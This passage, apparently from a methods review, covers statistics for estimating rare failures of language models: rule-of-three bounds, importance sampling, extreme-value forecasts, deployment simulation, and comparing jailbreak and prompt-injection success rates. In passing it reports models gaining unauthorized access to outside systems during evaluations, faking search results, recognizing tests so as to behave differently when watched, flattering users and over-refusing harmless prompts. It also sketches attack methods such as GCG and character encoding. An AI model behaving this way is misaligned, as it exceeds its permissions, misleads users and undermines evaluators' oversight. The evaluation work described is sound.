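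[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of showing no failures, and a model that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should respond to a result with no failures by lowering the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7%.

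A test of 299 prompts is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, because a model that fails that often has just under a 5% chance of passing without a failure. But a model that fails half as often, 0.5% of the time, would still have only a 22% chance of passing. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 prompts.

Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. When the lower rate is half the higher one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a higher rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

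A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean test. The table shows how much each result changes the odds between a rate and half that rate, with 520 prompts:

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.8 times toward the lower rate |
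| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.95 times toward the higher rate |

The failure outweighs the clean test when the higher rate is below about 0.13%. If the lower rate is r times the higher one, this crossing point is approximately

log(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

so it falls as the test grows. Kaur presents the results above the crossing point as a case where a clean test is the stronger evidence. That is correct, but in the first two rows one failure is also evidence of safety. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is surprisingly few.

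The comparison also depends on the lower rate chosen. If the alternative to 0.1% is 0.001% instead of 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by about 60. A confirmed failure also proves that the model can fail in that way, a possibility that no number of tests without a failure can rule out.

Better attacks can provide more evidence than more prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then one-ninth as likely to fail against a dangerous model as against an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). A test with no failures would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable models, the likelihood ratio is only 0.67 (0.1/0.15), because the team breaks nearly every model. These success rates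 are invented for illustration, and Kaur notes that few laboratories publish real ones. A campaign of 100 attempts counts as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

### When the tests are not independent

The rule of three depends on the number of independent tests, which can be smaller than the number of prompts. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike. If none of the 1,000 answers is a failure, they still count as only 100 tests, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%.

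Usually the wordings agree only partly. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of related prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the correlated results for the final interval. But a clean test can't be used to estimate the correlation, since every result is the same. The tester has to take it from an earlier test that had some failures.

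Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Model B from the first section always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. It has a 0.004% chance of showing no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each, but a 37% chance in a test of 100 prompts with ten answers each. For model A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, the chance is 0.004% in both tests.

Published results don't always make clear what counts as one test. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful answers to four of them. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Each of those four prompts could have had between one and five harmful answers, so the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

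When testers draw prompts at random, the trials stay independent even if failures concentrate on a few inputs, but a hand-picked list can miss those inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. A list of test questions that left out 2/7 would miss about four-fifths of those failures, however long it was. The researchers counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong, which removes random slips and makes the failures more concentrated.

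### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives one of the few counts of a serious failure. The company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 0.0021%, or 1 in 47,000. If the incidents are independent, the exact 95% interval is about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. At the observed rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of showing no incidents. Even at the top of the interval, the chance would be 94%. If the test showed none, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, about 140 times the observed rate.

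The incidents were not really independent. They involved six runs, all in environments that one outside partner had built, and four of the runs affected the same organization. A test might have found an incident much sooner by using only those environments, or never found one by leaving them out. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 1 in 23,500, but at that rate 1,000 runs would still have a 96% chance of showing nothing.

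Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts its search had missed, for a total of seven runs. The fourth incident came from runs outside the original 141,006, so dividing four by that number would be wrong. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, roughly 2,600 times lower than the first rate. The difference comes almost entirely from which transcripts are in the denominator. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had no warning of misconduct this severe from its tests before release.

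### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries. A tester who repeats the request needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Importance sampling* reduces the work by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighting each answer to correct for the alteration.

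Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the failure probability of a single request. If the altered model gives k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give that exact answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model would. Each can be calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. The last factor, h(xᵢ), is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

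The estimate is correct on average because the altered model produces an answer x with probability Q(x), and multiplying by the weight P(x)/Q(x) gives P(x). Suppose the altered model makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its answers are harmful instead of 0.01%. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 answers, the tester should find about 50 harmful ones, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. In 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

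In this ideal case, direct sampling would need more than 1,000 times as many answers for the same precision. The reduction is smaller in practice because an altered model makes some harmful answers far more likely and others only slightly more likely. The weights then vary, and a few heavily weighted answers can largely determine the estimate.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, comparing its estimates with those from the 10,000 direct answers per request mentioned in the first section. With 1,000 answers from the altered model, most estimates were close to the direct ones. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues report that 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts. For any number of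 answers, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The first section gave the direct results for two of the five models. The full set is:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most-likely answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
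| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows the observed ASR@10,000, which the judge's false alarms can inflate. Importance sampling doesn't remove these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, rightly or wrongly.

The comparison is also less informative for the rarest failures, because it left out requests for which the 10,000 direct answers contained no failure. If a request's true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, the direct sample has a 10% chance of containing a failure, and if it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. Some of the importance-sampling estimates were far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to check with any feasible number of direct samples.

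As Angell and colleagues use it, the method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

Testers can use the same idea to choose prompts. Kim and colleagues started with random versions of each mathematics problem, gradually favored the names and numbers that had produced failures, and reweighted the results to correct for this. Random selection needed 1 to 17 times as many prompts in most cases, and 156 times as many in the best case. That best case used the majority vote of 16 answers as the result. With a vote of four answers on the same problem, the method saved almost no prompts because the failures were less concentrated. The method was precise enough to distinguish two models whose failure rates on one problem were 0.025% and 0.061%.

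### A precise estimate that misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The estimate leaves out any harmful answer that the altered model never produces, and it will usually miss one that the altered model produces very rarely.

Suppose the original model answers a request with insults once in 10,000 tries and with dangerous medical advice once in 1,000 tries, so its true failure probability is 0.11%. The altered model gives insults 10% of the time but gives the medical advice only once in a million tries. A tester who draws 500 answers from the altered model will almost certainly see about 50 insults and no dangerous medical advice. The tester's estimate of the original model's failure probability will then be about 0.01%, one-eleventh of the true value, with a misleadingly narrow 95% interval from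 0.007% to 0.013%.

The estimate is still correct on average, but that doesn't make a single test useful. About one test in 2,000 will include the medical advice, whose weight of 1,000 will raise the estimated probability to about 2, which is impossible. The other 1,999 tests will give estimates that are too low, and nothing in their results will show it. Drawing ten times as many answers would narrow the interval around the wrong value and still miss the medical advice 99.5% of the time.

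One protection is to mix in answers from the original model. Kim and colleagues do this for prompts, drawing 10% to 50% of them from the original distribution, which stops any weight from becoming very large. If half of the 500 answers in the example came from the original model, the tester's chance of seeing the medical advice at least once would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 22%, but most tests would still miss it. Building several altered models that fail in different ways would help more, if the tester can think of the right kinds of failure.

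### Forecasting the worst prompts

Importance sampling covers only the prompts a tester already has. A released model will receive far more, and some will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst of these prompts will be from how failure probabilities rise among the worst test prompts.

They first convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

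ψ = −log(−log p).

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1%, and 0.4 when p is 50%. It has no upper limit, so a forecast of the score can keep rising without giving a probability above 1.

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, provides the next step. The largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For the type called *Gumbel*, the share of draws above a high value falls exponentially as the value rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for high scores

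log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line, and the forecast extends it:

1. Estimate the failure probability of every test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, which is −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with a sign error.)
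5. Convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest score is −2.2 (a failure probability of 0.012%), and the fitted line puts the highest at −1.5 (1.1%). The predicted highest score rises by 0.7 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast failure probability for the worst prompt is 11% among 10,000 prompts, 33% among 100,000 and 58% among a million.

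The line supplies three measures of risk. *Worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among n prompts. *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, as in the earlier example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

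In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk for 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They compared their method with fitting a log-normal distribution to all the scores, which means that ordinary prompts largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. Across all the test sizes, their method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so their method tended to overestimate the risk.

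Its forecasts can still be far off. Its average error in worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method's advantage over the log-normal method was largest for behavior frequency, where its average error was a factor of about 6, compared with several thousand for the log-normal method. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test prompts and up to 500,000 later ones, its error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 330 for the log-normal method. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, it was again more accurate for individual questions, but the two methods were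 about equally accurate for scores that combined ten questions.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, such as a statement of which ingredients make a toxic gas, because it can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. But a model can reveal the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while using the highest probability found in the test as the forecast was off by a factor of about 3. The true probabilities were much higher than in the main experiments, which left less room for large errors.

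The straight line is an assumption, which Jones and colleagues justify partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, but mainly by showing that it fits. The assumption would be wrong if the worst prompts differed in kind from the rest. For example, if 1 prompt in 50,000 contained a phrase that always made the model fail, a test of 900 prompts would have a 98% chance of including none of them. The ten highest scores would then come only from ordinary prompts.

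### From test queries to unseen ones

Forecasts of this kind need accurate failure probabilities for individual prompts, which Angell and colleagues can supply through importance sampling. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is τ or less. If n new prompts come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1 prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, a set of 5,000 new prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such prompt.

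In a test of this, another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. A single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a request.

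Angell and colleagues then split the 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% to estimate F, and predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds. However, nearly all the "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests already used to estimate F. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that a given request had none in the first group was only about 1 in 7,500. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same group would make the test harder and better show how well the predictions extend to requests that nobody has tried.

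The formula also needs information about the distribution above τ. If no test prompt exceeds τ, the observed F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. The tester then has to extend the distribution with a fitted tail, such as the straight line.

### When the prompts change

A bound or forecast applies to the kind of prompts in the test. If a share w of real queries is of a kind that the test leaves out, a clean test can't rule out failure on all of them. The upper bound for real use is then roughly

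w + (1 − w) × 3/n.

If a test omits a language used in 1% of queries, all of those queries could fail without the test detecting it. A run of 1,000 prompts with no failures then gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the overall failure rate, and a million such prompts lower it only to about 1%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* shows how much the estimated probability of a rare event can depend on the source of the prompts. Its method turns random numbers into strings of words and estimates how often these make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. It works in stages. For example, it finds a length that a tenth of the answers exceed, generates more prompts like the ones that produced those answers, and finds a greater length that a tenth of the new answers exceed. After three stages, the estimated probability of an answer exceeding the third length is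 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 model answers can be enough, and the tester needs no access to the model's parameters. But the results varied substantially depending on which model turned the numbers into words, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in real use.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and did not study what happens when they don't. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. In 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, the predicted rates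 were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real product rather than from changed prompts, since they remained when Williams and colleagues repeated the test with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

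This is reassuring about gradual change, since the models were successive versions of the same product, but it is much weaker evidence about a model with new abilities that attract new uses. Gradual change also makes simple forecasts hard to improve on. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior.

Tests based on real conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling again. This would still miss failures that only new kinds of conversation can cause.

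### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were often enough for the model to recognize a test.

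Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In two groups of tests for misaligned behavior, the model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were much more realistic, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on each of three measures of test awareness.

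Suppose a model fails on 1% of real queries, recognizes 99% of test prompts, and never fails when it recognizes a test. Its failure rate in the test is 0.01%. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the failure rate on real queries.

Likelihood ratios have the same weakness, because a clean test result is poor evidence of safety if a dangerous model would also pass. Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the fault, to measure how often the test detects it. But if the new model recognizes tests and the reference model doesn't, this check will overstate how well the test detects the fault in the new model. Importance sampling could estimate the 0.01% with fewer answers, and an extreme-value forecast could extend that estimate to more prompts of the same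 kind, but neither would reveal the 1%.

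## Reading and comparing published scores

People usually use safety scores to decide which of two models is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons have no sound basis, even when both scores are called attack success rates.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. To define the probability, testers have to specify what counts as a success, what kinds of harmful request the attacker makes, and what resources and access the attacker has. A comparison of two rates is meaningful if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own accurately. For example, comparing two-year survival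 on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not be meaningful, even if both estimates had narrow confidence intervals.

A 2023 study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The study ran 500 search steps for each request and then sampled one answer. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model samples its words. The study tried 49 sampling settings with eight answers each, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 answers for the judge. The 89% is therefore close to an attack success rate over 392 attempts (ASR@392), while the 31% is a rate for a single attempt (ASR@1). If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, it has a 98% chance of complying at least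 once in 392 attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures can't establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 answers per request at each temperature setting from two Llama 2 models. At almost every setting, about 20% of answers succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, so the average barely changed.

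Repeating a request unchanged can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. One study tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each, and the best reached a success rate of 88% on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's 160 requests to the same model, unaltered, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, and some of the successes may have been incoherent text because the temperature was so high.

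Many of those 160 requests were also not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. One rewrites the request repeatedly, and the other, DeepInception, hides it inside a science-fiction story. With up to 25 answers per request for rewriting and one for DeepInception, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. When each attack was allowed at most five answers per request, rewriting scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers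 may not explain the whole reversal.

Published scores also differ because researchers often report an attack's result at its best settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine versions of one attack on Mistral 7B. The average success rate was 40% and the best was 69%. Three of the versions differed only in their instructions to the attacking model, and at least one of those three succeeded on 88% of requests. They recommend publishing all three kinds of figure. Some of the increase from 69% to 88% may come from having three tries instead of one.

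### What a common test can rank

To make scores easier to compare, evaluators can give every model the same prompts, number of attempts and judge. The resulting rates may not match those in real use, but the order of the models could still be informative. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defends using ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, to rank models in this way. Error rates on ImageNet don't carry over to other sets of images, but models that do better on it also tend to do better on those sets. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that more than nine in ten pairs of ranked AI agents kept their order on new tasks.

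Those new tasks were similar to the old ones. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on common-sense tests with their rankings on tasks people might use them for, and a model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two.

A common safety test ranks models by how often they fail on a particular set of prompts, within a fixed number of attempts, according to a particular judge. A developer can use that ranking to check whether a new version handles known attacks better than the old one, but it is much weaker evidence that the new version is safer in general.

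Even this limited ranking can be wrong if the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more harmful answers from one model and raises more false alarms on the other. They also cite a published case in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

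### What a pooled score conceals

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports prompt-injection results separately for each setting in which the model works. These are the results for coding and web browsing when the model reasons before it acts:

| | Coding | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A program trained against earlier Claude models | Professional testers, working against Opus 4.7 |
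| Test scenarios | 40 | 129 |
| Successful attempts, no safeguards | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | 57.5% within 200 attempts | 62.8% within 10 attempts |
| Successful attempts, with safeguards | 2.09% | 0.5% |

The 7.03% rate for coding and the 31.5% rate for browsing are both per attempt, but the browsing rate counts only planted instructions that the model viewed. The attackers and the difficulty of the scenarios also differ, so the figures don't prove that browsing is inherently four times as risky as coding. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, browsing has a lower rate than coding.

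A single average over both settings would depend on how many attempts came from each. The table treats the two rates as if Anthropic had measured them in the same way, and combines them in different proportions:

| Share of attempts in the browser | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| 90% | 29.1% | 36.2% |

The pooled rate for Opus 4.8 triples from top to bottom, although the model stays the same. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.8 in coding (2.34%) and worse in browsing (40.0%), so it looks safer only when browsing makes up less than about 36% of attempts.

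A pooled rate can also rise when a model improves in every setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 12.71% in coding and 50.7% in browsing, both worse than Opus 4.8's. If a company used Sonnet with 10% of attempts in the browser, the pooled rate would be 16.5%. If it then switched to Opus 4.8 and browsing grew to 50% of attempts, the rate would rise to 19.3%.

Splitting results by setting leaves fewer scenarios in each. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, points to a fourfold increase in successful attacks on computer use, where the model operates a desktop. With safeguards and 200 attempts, the rate rose from 14.3% for Opus 4.7 to 57.1% for Opus 4.8. But the test had only 14 scenarios, so these figures represent 2 and 8 scenarios, with 95% intervals of roughly 2% to 43% and 29% to 82%. The success rate per attempt also rose, from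 0.61% to 5.11%, so the model probably got worse, but "fourfold" is far too precise. In the same test, safeguards appeared to raise the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic traced this to one scenario, where the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts with safeguards and never without them.

Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI reported a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 on prompt injection, where higher is better. That score covers known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Anthropic's 31.5% failure rate comes from people who developed new attacks in web browsers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 3.7% failure rate a reader might calculate from OpenAI's score.

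A later score of zero also doesn't prove that the problem is solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios with a successful attack is still about 2.3%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### Why refusal rates need harmless prompts

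A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found a real case close to this in their September 2026 study of encoded prompts. They replaced letters with look-alike characters, a common way to try to bypass a model's safety training, and told the model to work with the encoded text. Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The *harm gap* is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones.

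| Model | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, encoded | Harm gap, encoded | Harm gap, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 82 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points | 81 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points | 79 points |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points | 37 points |

Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, though it looks like the safest model if only the harmful requests are counted. Much of this refusal came from the instructions about encoding, not the strange characters. When Zhang and colleagues put the same instructions around ordinary text, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%.

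A test without harmless prompts can also miss an improvement. Between the earliest and latest training checkpoints that Tülu's developers published, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell slightly, from 99% to 94%, while refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. A benchmark with only harmful requests would show no improvement, or even a slight decline.

Refusing all encoded text could be reasonable, since few ordinary users send it, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. They tested only small models, and the result depends on the encoding. With letters in a mathematical bold font, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero. The gap shouldn't replace the two refusal rates, because a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both have a gap of zero.

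### Choosing where the prompts come from

Prompts chosen because they cause trouble can't show how often ordinary users will see a failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces Deployment Simulation, the method behind the forecasts of ChatGPT misbehavior in the previous section. OpenAI draws past conversations at random from recent use and has a new model write the next answer in each. A grading model labels the answers for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automatic search looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI grades the model's real conversations the same way to check the forecasts.

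Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and conversations in products that other companies build on the models. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

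The median error was a factor of 1.5. In OpenAI's example, the forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate was 10. The method was especially good at predicting large changes. In 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts was correct 7 times.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed a lot, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, and across all 20 the simulation was not more accurate. These comparisons also use the same grading model before and after release. If that model never detects a certain kind of deception, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate.

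OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends separate attack tests for rare, severe failures. The simulation also covers only one new answer per conversation. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, its imitations fooled a model looking for fakes 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

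As OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing between similar models.

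### A worked report

Suppose a bank wants to replace the model behind its customer assistant and will accept harmful answers to at most 2% of messages. Customers type questions or upload documents. The bank's report on this invented evaluation might look like this:

| Item | Report | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are fewer than 2% of answers to ordinary customer messages harmful? | The score measures resistance to determined attackers |
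| Prompt source | Random messages from last month: 80% typed, 20% with a document | The result covers new products or new kinds of customer |
| n and t | 2,000 messages, 10 answers each, at the settings customers get | The 20,000 answers are 20,000 independent tests |
| Mean | 1.3% (95% interval 0.9% to 1.8%) | A model that scores 1.2% must be safer |
| Judge errors | People confirmed 240 of 437 flagged answers; the judge caught 90 of 100 known harmful answers | Every flag is a failure, or the judge found every failure |
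| 1 and 10 attempts | 1.2% of single answers failed; 5.0% of messages failed within 10 attempts | Asking again adds no risk |
| By setting | Typed: 0.5% (0.4% to 0.6%); documents: 4.0% (2.2% to 5.8%) | A change in the overall rate must come from the model |
| Worst 1% of messages | 20 messages caused about 63% of failures | Failures are spread evenly, with nothing specific to fix |
| Harmless messages | The model refused 2%, the same as the old model | The model is safe only because it refuses more |
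| Failures never seen | No leak of another customer's data; upper bound 0.15% of messages | The model can't leak data |

The confirmed failure rate is 1.2% (240 of 20,000 answers). Dividing it by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives the mean of 1.3%. The interval includes the uncertainty in that sensitivity and treats each message, rather than each answer, as one independent test. Treating all the answers as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 1.1% to 1.5%. The rows on attempts, settings and worst messages use confirmed failures without correcting for sensitivity.

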